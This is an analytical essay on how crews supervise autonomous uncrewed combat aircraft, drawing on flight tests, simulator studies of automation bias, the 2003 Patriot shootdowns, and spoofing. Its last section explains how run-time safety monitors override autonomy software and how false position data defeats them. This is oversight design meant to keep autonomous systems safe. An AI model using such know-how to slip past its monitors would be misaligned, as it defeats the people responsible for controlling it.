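$$\text{number of aircraft} = 1 + \frac{\text{time one can be left alone}}{\text{time each contact takes}}$$

If each aircraft can operate unattended for 270 seconds and each contact takes 30 seconds, a full-time supervisor can deal with nine others before the first needs attention again, and can therefore direct ten in total.

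A fighter pilot has much less time to supervise other aircraft. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Greg Search, 2026) describes a pilot flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy who can send an instruction only once every five minutes. If that slot lasts 30 seconds, the pilot can give a tenth of the attention that the full-time supervisor can, and can direct one aircraft. To direct four, the pilot would have to either leave each alone for 19.5 minutes between contacts, in which it could fly 234 km at 200 metres a second, or cut each contact to 7.5 seconds.

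The formula assumes that aircraft need attention in turn, but real requests bunch together. If the ten aircraft request help at random times and the length of each contact also varies randomly, with the same averages as before, an aircraft waits about a minute for the supervisor, who is still idle 17 per cent of the time. With five aircraft, the average wait is about 16 seconds. If the fighter pilot's single wingman requests help at a random moment, it waits two minutes on average and up to four and a half. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the wingman does in the meantime, which the formula also leaves out.

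It leaves out the time a person needs to remember what each aircraft was doing. It also treats the aircraft as independent, although the supervisor may have to reassign the others when one wingman drops a task. Good autonomy software can also add to the crew's work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) summarises research that found operators' workload rises when automation replans often. If the software improves an aircraft's route every two minutes and asks the crew to look at it each time, the crew can leave that aircraft alone for less time.

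The quality of the communications link also affects how well a crew can supervise. Southern (2010), in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, simulated a team of uncrewed vehicles with a computer model of their operator, checked against results from real people. Searching an area was fairly robust to poor communications, but tracking targets and destroying hostile ones got worse as message delays grew. Southern found no evidence that more frequent replanning by the operator made up for the loss.

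Much higher numbers are possible if the supervisor rarely has to intervene. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. American civil rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. Search says he can fly one drone if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas.

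### An inappropriate turn

Search is a US Air Force test pilot and was the first in the service to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the YFQ-42A. His article, published in September 2026, describes flight tests from the previous autumn. His job was to override the autonomy software if necessary, and he compares the job to handling a dog.

On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold an altitude and an airspeed inside a marked area and work out which way to turn to stay inside it. This would have been easy for a human or an autopilot with fixed rules, but the aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He stepped in and commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision. A specialist in the software was on call throughout, which will not be the case in combat.

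Test pilots instinctively stop a machine that does something unexpected, and current procedures support that instinct by treating surprises as malfunctions. But autonomy software, Search argues, can behave in a way that is "both correct and unexpected". If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot would make a small adjustment, while the software might stop following the boundary and cut across to cover more ground. An operator who overrides every such choice loses much of what the Air Force is paying for, and Search argues that a service unwilling to allow any latitude should buy remotely controlled drones or missiles instead.

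He wants the Air Force to write a common manual on commanding these aircraft, organised around supervision instead of a particular airframe. The service already has such manuals for flight testing and evacuating casualties by air. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes on operating Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which Search has reviewed, but he says operators still have no guidance on judging whether an aircraft that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken".

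The manual would grade tasks by their difficulty for the software. An aircraft trained for close air support in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape, though a human pilot would find that ranking absurd. The manual would also express risk as a probability and use simulators to map where the software is reliable. Finally, it would consider how often the operator can give commands. A task that needs frequent instructions would count as harder for an operator in a fast-moving fighter than for one at a ground station.

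Search rejects three other ways to provide this guidance. Orders from senior leaders would take the choice away from the people who have to fight with the aircraft, and a manual that only tells crews to expect the unexpected would be too vague. Directive 3000.09 could cover the subject, but it is the wrong place for limits on particular parts of a system. Search would still keep target selection and the use of weapons out of the software's control. The views are the author's own and not Air Force policy.

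The proposal to include the operator's available time is the strongest part, because the same aircraft could be safe to command from a tanker and unsafe from a fighter. The argument for tolerating surprises has less support. Search describes only one live surprise, a bad one, and gives no figures for how often an unexpected choice turned out well.

### The case for predictable behaviour

Other people have to plan around an aircraft, and most of them can't ask the software what it is doing. The air traffic supervisors in NASA's lost-link simulations cared more about knowing in advance which procedure an aircraft would follow than about which procedure it was. A fighter pilot flying close to a wingman has the same need and only seconds to react. Search accepts that there is good reason for existing procedures to assume predictable behaviour, and his own remedy for the bad turn was to choose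 a heading before take-off.

Whether a pilot should let a wingman's surprising choices stand depends on how much harm an error could do. Suppose a wingman makes ten such choices, of which eight save 10 km each and two are errors. Letting all ten stand saves 80 km, so it is worthwhile only if each error does less harm than 40 km of extra flying. That may well be true on patrol in empty airspace. Near a crewed fighter, where an error could cause a collision, the pilot should probably stop surprising choices even if only one in a thousand is an error.

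This suggests making some of the software's behavior predictable and letting it choose the rest. For example, a wingman could keep to agreed heights and distances near other aircraft, and choose its own search pattern once it is alone in its area. The pilot would then have fewer surprises to judge, and would not have to judge any of them instantly.

Radio silence strengthens the case for predictability. Search's manual would teach operators to assess a surprise as it happens, but a pilot who receives no reports from the wingman won't know one has occurred.

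### An F-22 and a simulated F/A-18

In the October 2026 demonstration, an F-22 and a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and met in the air during a flight of several hours. The F-22 pilot then sent the uncrewed aircraft an updated mission plan over a tactical data link, according to Libertad Digital's *El futuro del combate aéreo pasa una prueba fundamental* (2026). Sending a plan and leaving the software to carry it out is close to goals-only supervision, which best suits a busy pilot and an unreliable link.

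Crewed fighters had flown alongside collaborative combat aircraft during the summer without controlling them, as D'Urso (2026) notes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, so the F-22's control of a YFQ-44A in flight was a step forward. The Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres or combat tasks the YFQ-44A performed, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software had to decide or how much attention the pilot had to give the drone.

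Neither Stassis nor ExecutiveGov, both reporting the Air Force's announcement, mentions jamming or a lost link. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists interference and interrupted communications among the conditions the Air Force still has to test. The F-22 would be a demanding aircraft for those tests. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* reports that extremely strict limits on the fighter's emissions have made it hard for the F-22 to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft. For that earlier flight, in October 2025, L3Harris fitted new radios to both aircraft, and the pilot directed the MQ-20 from a tablet.

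In the US Navy's test in December 2025, a single virtual F/A-18 directed two drones. Nobody had to fly a real fighter at the same time, so the test provides little evidence about a pilot's workload. NAVAIR's announcement does not mention link loss. The test followed a demonstration in August that had checked the drones' flight controls and basic autonomous behaviour.

In a training event at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the pilots of a real F-16C and a real F-15E also controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries each, according to Hodges in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. Most studies of larger numbers take place in simulators.

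### What pilots manage in simulators

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots. In each of six scenarios, the pilots watched four uncrewed wingmen for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one wingman to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included a wingman that made errors. The faulty aircraft significantly raised the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other three. This is encouraging because a pilot who distrusted the whole group would have to supervise every aircraft more closely. Lyons warned that the sample was small and that the result needs replication.

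Keeping track of where the aircraft are may become difficult with even fewer aircraft. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) put five military helicopter pilots in a simulator and gradually gave them more drones, up to seven. The pilots assigned 44 tasks, and eight times they were instructed to look at a particular drone on the map. Cameras measured how long their eyes took to find it.

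The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 with three. Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots can track far fewer drones than the five to seven they had expected. The data support this only weakly, because the median fell back to 0.54 seconds with four drones and none of the differences was statistically significant. The pilots also didn't have to fly the helicopter during the experiment, which probably made the task easier than it would be in combat.

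Faster controls would help by shortening each contact. *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a dissertation from the German armed forces' university in Munich, develops four ways for a fighter pilot to assign a task: touchscreen buttons, touchscreen gestures, speech, and a combination of gaze and buttons. In four simulator studies with German Air Force pilots, the best method depended heavily on the situation, so Dudek recommends offering several.

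Dudek also compared software that proposes a plan with software that points out possible problems in the pilot's own plan and suggests alternatives. The second kind can make pilots better at noticing the software's errors, but each interaction takes longer. A pilot with one 30-second slot may not have time for it, but an operator aboard a tanker probably would.

Workload ratings alone are a poor guide to whether such help works. *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* describes a virtual-reality study of training for crews who will work with uncrewed aircraft. Perceived workload fell about equally in both groups, but their performance did not improve equally.

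### Displays that explain the software

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) found that a display explaining why the software proposed an action increased aviators' workload. They had expected it to reduce workload. They tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, who had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and manage fuel at the same time. Software could take over any of the four tasks, with a target reliability of 85 per cent for the moving circle and 80 per cent for the others.

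Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions, two with an extra panel that explained the automation and two without it. Within each pair, the software took over tasks by itself in one session and only suggested doing so in the other. The panel raised the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring and at understanding the situation. Letting them decide when to hand over a task improved their understanding and their trust. The best combination was no panel and voluntary handover.

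The panel showed an estimate of the aviator's workload and the thresholds at which the software would step in. It did not give reasons for a route, so the study is more a warning about giving aviators extra things to look at than about explanations in general. Results are better when the explanation bears directly on the choice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose an uncrewed vehicle for each mission with help from software that was right 75 per cent of the time. They used its advice more accurately when they could see how it had reached its recommendation, but seeing how confident it was did not help.

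In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested the effects of a recommendation separately from those of the information behind it. Participants decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation. More information made them faster and reduced their workload, but improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. These results fit the situation of a pilot with little time, who can check a recommended choice much more quickly than work one out from raw data.

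The link limits what a distant pilot can see. At 2,400 bits a second, a 10-kilobyte explanation takes 33 seconds to send, longer than the pilot's slot. A short code meaning "fuel" or "weather" takes a few milliseconds, and each aircraft can store the full wording before take-off. A crew aboard can see as much detail as it has time to read.

### A new route without headquarters' data

Pilots aboard may be doing other work while the software flies. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes an experiment in which pilots did combat tasks during real aerial manoeuvres while autonomy software apparently flew the aircraft. A system that guided the pilots' attention improved their performance, raised their trust and reduced their workload. It helped them decide when to watch the software, which is a different skill from judging whether its plan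 is right.

Suppose a transport crew under radio silence is flying the earlier route B, and the software proposes switching to route A because a broadcast has raised the estimated risk on B. The crew can check the fuel, the terrain, the weather on its own radar and whether A lies inside the area it may use. It can't check the broadcast report, and it doesn't know whether headquarters has since sent other aircraft along A. No public experiment appears to have tested a crew in this position.

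The nearest evidence comes from *Transparent systems, opaque results*, in which participants received advice to manoeuvre left or right. They followed it 75.3 per cent of the time when it was correct and 56.6 per cent of the time when it was wrong. They followed wrong advice more often with an explanatory display (60.6 per cent) than without one (51.3 per cent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

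By those figures, a person's review can make decisions worse. When there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly. If the software is right 75 per cent of the time and people respond as they did in that experiment, the final choice is right only 67 per cent of the time, because they reject so much good advice. Their review helps only when the software is right less than about 64 per cent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because a trained crew with its own instruments should do better and people's habits change with the reliability of the advice. The crew's approval is still most valuable when the crew has information the software lacks, such as a storm visible through the window.

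A useful display would therefore separate what the crew can check from what it has to take on trust. It would show the source and age of each input, mark the one that changed the recommendation, and give the margin between the routes' scores. With danger weighted at 2,000 km, route A scores better than B only if the risk on B is above about 2.1 per cent. The broadcast puts it at 2.5 per cent, which makes A better by the equivalent of just 7 km. A crew that sees this margin can tell that the choice is nearly even and stay on B, where headquarters expects it to be. If the broadcast had put the risk at 10 per cent, A would be ahead by about 170 km, and the crew would need a good reason of its own to reject the recommendation.

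## Errors the crew cannot detect

A good display can show the crew how old each figure is and how close the choice between two routes was, but not whether a figure is false. If the broadcast about route B was wrong, the software could work correctly and still send the transport the wrong way, and the crew would see a sensible recommendation with a recent time stamp.

### Correct reasoning from false inputs

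If false satellite signals place an aircraft 3 km west of its true position, the autonomy software steers 3 km east to return to the route, and the map then shows the aircraft exactly on it. The terrain warning compares the false position with stored ground heights and detects no obstacle. The fuel page calculates the distance home from the same position, and the border warning uses it too. All four displays agree because they share the same error, so the crew sees no sign that the aircraft is 3 km off course and may be heading for a ridge.

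An inertial navigation system offers a partial check on the satellite position. It works out position by adding up the aircraft's own accelerations, so outside signals can't mislead it directly, but it typically drifts by a kilometre or two an hour. A sudden 3 km jump in the satellite position would therefore stand out, but the same error building up over two hours could pass for ordinary drift. Many aircraft also use the satellite position to correct the inertial one, so false signals shift both. The check works only if the aircraft also keeps an uncorrected inertial position. A crew aboard might also notice a river in the wrong place, unless cloud hides the ground.

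In June 2013 a University of Texas at Austin team led by Todd Humphreys tested false GPS signals, with permission, on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a yacht in the Mediterranean. The team transmitted the signals from on board, and they gradually took over from the real ones without setting off an alarm. When the false position drifted off the planned line, the crew corrected their course, which took the real yacht off the line while the electronic chart showed it going straight. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to forge, so the test is better evidence of what a crew would see than of how easily an enemy could mislead a fighter. Military Embedded Systems reports that opponents use false signals in combat and in large exercises.

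A mistaken identification can spread in the same way. If one aircraft classifies a friendly jet as hostile and shares the result, every other aircraft in the group may display it as hostile. A pilot may then believe that several aircraft have identified the jet independently, when only one has.

### What an odd action says about a fault

With false inputs, the aircraft may do nothing that looks strange. An unexpected manoeuvre at least gives the crew a clue, but it is often a weak one. Suppose 2 per cent of flights have a fault in the autonomy software. Odd behaviour appears in 60 per cent of the faulty flights and in 10 per cent of the sound ones, where the software has merely found a solution that nobody expected. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an odd action comes from a fault:

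$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{odd}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.10} \approx 11\%$$

In 10,000 flights, 120 faulty aircraft and 980 sound ones behave oddly. Another 80 faulty aircraft behave normally, so a crew that watches only for odd behaviour will miss two in five of the faulty aircraft.

A crew that always overrides odd behaviour will therefore be wrong about eight times for each time it is right. A crew that never does will let all 120 visible faults run. Suppose that overriding a sound choice wastes 10 km of flying, and that letting a fault run wastes 20 km in empty sky but does harm worth 2,000 km near another aircraft, because of the risk of collision. If a tenth of the odd actions happen near another aircraft, the totals are:

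| Rule | Sound choices overridden | Faults left to run | Cost per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always override | 980 | 0 | 9,800 km |
| Never override | 0 | 120 | 26,160 km |
| Override only near other aircraft | 98 | 108 | 3,140 km |

The break-even point is 980 divided by 120, or about 8.2, so the crew should override when a fault would do more than about eight times as much harm as a needless override. Here that means more than 82 km. This assumes the crew has a safe alternative to order, as Search did when he sent his aircraft onto a heading chosen before take-off.

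The answer also depends on how common faults are. If a new software version raises the share of faulty flights to 10 per cent, 40 per cent of odd actions are due to a fault, and the break-even point falls from 82 km to 15 km. Search warns that even an agent with ten thousand years of perfect training data would make mistakes if the latest update had a bug. Crews should be quicker to intervene in the weeks after an update, though nobody is likely to know the true fault rate that soon.

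More evidence helps if it is independent. Suppose the crew asks the aircraft for a reason, and can confirm that reason 90 per cent of the time if the aircraft is sound and 30 per cent of the time if it is faulty. Confirming the reason lowers the chance of a fault from 11 per cent to about 4 per cent, and failing to confirm it raises the chance to 46 per cent. A crew aboard can ask for a reason under radio silence, but a distant crew cannot. If the crew aboard checks the reason against a display that uses the same position data as the aircraft, it will confirm the reason even when the position is false.

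### Over-reliance and disuse

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not alert them to it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. The opposite fault, disuse, is ignoring an aid that is right.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button at points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18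 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was 94. Warning people that software makes mistakes is therefore not enough. The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events against 84 without it. But in military use, an enemy can create the cases where the aid fails.

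Like students, professionals can be misled by a computer. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that in simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other signs of an engine fire were available. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers.

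Other research finds a weaker effect. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had specialists doing tasks from their own work. Several of the nine paid people online to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in, so they had little reason to question the suggestion. The radiologists' results show that expertise on a familiar task isn't complete protection, but a pilot whose life depends on the answer probably checks more carefully than a paid online participant.

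*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the closest experiment to military identification. In it, 236 US Army cadets at West Point identified pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds to answer, then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. Military training may explain the gap, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

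Reliance on AI can rise with familiarity before it falls. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an earlier version of the same test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people with middling knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. A short introductory course could conceivably make a crew more trusting of AI than no course would.

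Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make disuse the much more common error. That figure is probably too high. They count 516 trials for the cadets, which is almost exactly the number of times cadets would have received AI advice of any kind in the easier rounds. The total therefore seems to include people who kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it.

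Better evidence of disuse comes from alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a flying task while a display warned of approaching traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots obeyed the warnings less and flew better, because they wasted less attention on the alerts. Ignoring a poor alarm can be sensible, but a crew with that habit will also ignore a real one. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification.

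Adding a second crew member does not reliably prevent over-reliance on automation. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when the experimenters explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. This helps only when crews have the time and means to verify it.

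### Approval without time or a second source

Suppose software is wrong in 5 per cent of its proposals, and a crew with its own source of information catches four in five of these errors, but needs 90 seconds for each check. If the crew always has two minutes, the error rate falls to 1 per cent. The rate stays at 5 per cent if the crew has only one minute, or if it has hours but can look only at the software's own display, although the log records in all three cases that a person approved the action.

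*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this came about in American air defence. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked for more than 35 years with Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The rules required "positive human control" of such systems but never clearly defined it. Officials and developers considered the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

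### The Tornado shot down in March 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. Patriot screens show the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the operators saw a missile symbol where there was a Tornado descending towards its base.

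The computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other features. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the mistake. In this system, a radar sends a coded signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery's equipment for the encrypted version was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit might not show. Ground crew had tested the IFF before the engines started,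 and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The crew could use the procedure for returning with a broken IFF only if they knew about the fault.

The missing reply was also one of the features the computer used to classify a track as a hostile missile. When the battery interrogated the Tornado and got no answer, the silence would have looked like separate confirmation, even though it was the same evidence.

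The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It therefore could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, and that the poor connection might also explain the missing codes. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. They fired in self-defence, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation, like the British one, found they had followed the rules of engagement.

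The Ministry of Defence found that the crew were fully trained, but to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats instead of Iraqi ones, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The US Army's own board judged the standard of training more harshly, calling Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard" (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Earlier tests had shown that the system could misclassify tracks, but the training did not reflect this. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skills at keeping track of everything else in the air.

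The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war and found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone". It also judged that largely automatic operation, which suits heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a war with some 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine ballistic missile engagements. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to one enemy missile.

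That ratio makes even a small error rate dangerous. Suppose one friendly flight in 100 fails to answer, and one in 100 of those also fits a missile's profile. There would then be 0.4 such flights for every enemy missile. Even if every missile fits the profile, about 29 per cent of the tracks that look hostile on both counts would be friendly. An operator trained to trust the symbol would have no reason to suspect that the friendly share was anywhere near that high.

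Giving humans more of the decisions also has drawbacks. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of those engagements clear successes and the ninth a probable one. After Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to wait for approval, so this disuse by a whole organisation in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

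The Patriot battery was on the ground and fired at what seemed to be a missile aimed at it. An aircraft choosing a route usually has more time and can turn back, so the Tornado case is weak evidence about ordinary rerouting. It applies much better to an armed wingman in radio silence, which would also classify what it detects by criteria loaded beforehand, with little outside information and perhaps less than a minute to decide. An aircraft that switches off its transponder to stay hidden is also in the Tornado's position, because it looks the same to a friendly battery as one whose transponder has failed. Its crew have to rely on the battery's operators knowing their route.

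### The same fault in every aircraft

If four aircraft each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a flight, and they fail independently, all four will fail together once in 100 million flights (0.01⁴). If the 1 per cent comes entirely from a software fault that all four carry, and the same conditions trigger it in each, they will all fail together once in 100 flights. Real groups fall between these cases, and even when shared faults cause only a small part of each aircraft's risk, they account for most of the chance that all four fail together.

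| Share of each aircraft's failures that comes from a common cause | All four fail together |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million flights |
| 1 per cent | Once in 10,000 flights |
| 10 per cent | Once in 1,000 flights |
| All | Once in 100 flights |

A shared fault is also harder to notice. If one wingman of four turns the wrong way, the pilot can see it leave the others, but if all four make the same wrong turn, the manoeuvre looks like good coordination. Comparing the aircraft catches only the faults they don't share, and a majority vote among the four would confirm the wrong turn as correct.

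If a tenth of failures are shared, a visible failure in one aircraft raises the chance that any other given aircraft has also failed from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. That could justify moving all four away from the fighter, even though the other three are probably still sound.

According to Search, all the variants of the US Air Force's uncrewed wingmen share an autonomy core. Crews can therefore learn one system and engineers can correct the whole fleet quickly, but a new fault can spread just as quickly. Airliners provide a precedent. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft belonging to different airlines crashed, killing 346 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, attributes both crashes to complications from the same new flight-control software, which Boeing had not explained well to pilots. The pilots also did not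 respond as Boeing had assumed they would when it assessed the danger.

Using different software in each aircraft would reduce the risk without removing it. Two teams of programmers can misread the same ambiguous specification, and two neural networks can learn the same mistake from the same training data. False satellite signals can cause errors in every receiver in the area, whatever software the aircraft run.

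### Regaining contact

When a link returns, the crew may give orders based on a plan that the aircraft has since changed. Suppose the aircraft in the bridge order went silent at 13:00 on its way to photograph the two bridges. At 14:20 it found storms ahead, reached its risk limit and turned for home. At 15:00 the link comes back, but the crew's screen still shows the old plan, with the western bridge as the next waypoint. The crew sends "continue to next waypoint". The aircraft acknowledges and carries on towards the airfield, which is the next waypoint in its own plan. The crew believes the aircraft has agreed to fly to the bridge, and may wait several minutes for a photograph that it will not take. A crew can make a similar mistake if it assumes that the aircraft received a cancellation sent during the silence.

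A misunderstanding about mode contributed to Patriot's second shootdown of a friendly aircraft in 2003, in which a US Navy F/A-18 pilot died. Hawley explains that after the loss of the Tornado, units had left Patriot in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor detected the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent missile.

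The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. Nobody had lost contact with the batteries, but the same mistake would be more understandable from a crew after two hours of silence. It would partly help if the aircraft sent its mode, fuel and plan number before accepting new instructions. Each instruction could then include the number of the plan it belongs to, and the aircraft could reject any written for an older plan, though it should accept an authenticated recall whatever the plan number.

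Hawley notes that operators who have been out of the control loop are slower to detect a problem and slower to take the right action. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had to take over suddenly in 2009, when ice made the speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot switched off over the Atlantic. According to CSET, a flurry of warnings made it extremely hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and it crashed into the sea. When a data link returns, two hours of stored alerts can overwhelm operators in much the same way unless the software puts the ones that still matter first.

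Surprise is an especially poor sign of a fault when contact returns after a long silence, because most sound aircraft will have changed something by then. If 70 per cent of sound flights and 90 per cent of faulty ones look odd at that point, an odd position raises the chance of a fault only from 2 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. A crew that overrides the aircraft because it is 40 km from where they expected will nearly always be undoing a reasonable decision. If the aircraft is clear of other traffic and has fuel to spare, the crew should find out what changed and why before redirecting it.

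## Testing and on-board safeguards

When a crew can't check the software's choices in flight, other checks matter more. Engineers can test the software before flight, install a simpler program that stops dangerous manoeuvres, and study the aircraft's records after it lands.

### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor is simple, separately checked software that overrides the autonomy software when it is about to break a safety limit. It ignores the reasons for a manoeuvre and looks only at where the manoeuvre leads, so it works equally well with a graph search and with a neural network that nobody can interpret. A typical design repeats this cycle several times a second:

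1. **Predict.** The monitor projects the next seconds of flight, assuming that the autonomy software keeps control for one more cycle and a simple back-up controller then takes over.
2. **Compare.** It checks that path against limits on terrain, separation from other aircraft, the permitted area and fuel.
3. **Take over.** If the path breaks a limit, the back-up controller immediately flies a manoeuvre that engineers have tested beforehand, such as a climb or a steady turn.
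4. **Return control.** The autonomy software resumes once the aircraft is well inside its limits and the software's next plan passes the same check.

The prediction has to include the escape manoeuvre, because an aircraft that starts to turn at the boundary will cross it. For an aircraft flying straight at the edge of its area, the monitor must act at a distance of at least

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi} + e$$

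where v is the speed, t the delay before the turn takes effect, g the acceleration due to gravity, φ the bank angle and e the possible error in position. At 200 metres a second, with a two-second delay, a 45-degree bank and an error of 0.5 km, this comes to 5 km. A wind of 20 metres a second blowing towards the boundary would add about 0.7 km, so engineers have to decide how strong a wind to allow for.

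If the monitor returned control at the same 5 km, the autonomy software could steer toward the boundary again, and the two programs could alternate for an hour. Designers can set the monitor to return control only at 8 km, say, and to send the aircraft home after three takeovers. They also have to rank the limits. An aircraft between a ridge and the edge of its area may have to climb straight ahead over the ridge and leave the area, because a turn would hit the slope.

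A monitor can guarantee that the aircraft stays inside its area whatever the autonomy software does, provided the sensors and back-up controller work and the assumptions about wind and turning hold. If false satellite signals cause the monitor to place the aircraft 3 km farther inside the boundary than it really is, a 0.5 km error allowance will let the aircraft stray 2.5 km outside. The monitor therefore needs its own source of position data.

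An on-board safety monitor can't guarantee that the autonomy software chose the right task. If two silent aircraft both fly to task 2 and leave task 1 undone, neither monitor intervenes as long as each aircraft stays clear of the ground, inside its area and above its fuel reserve. An aircraft can also pass every check while photographing the wrong bridge.

### Monitors in service

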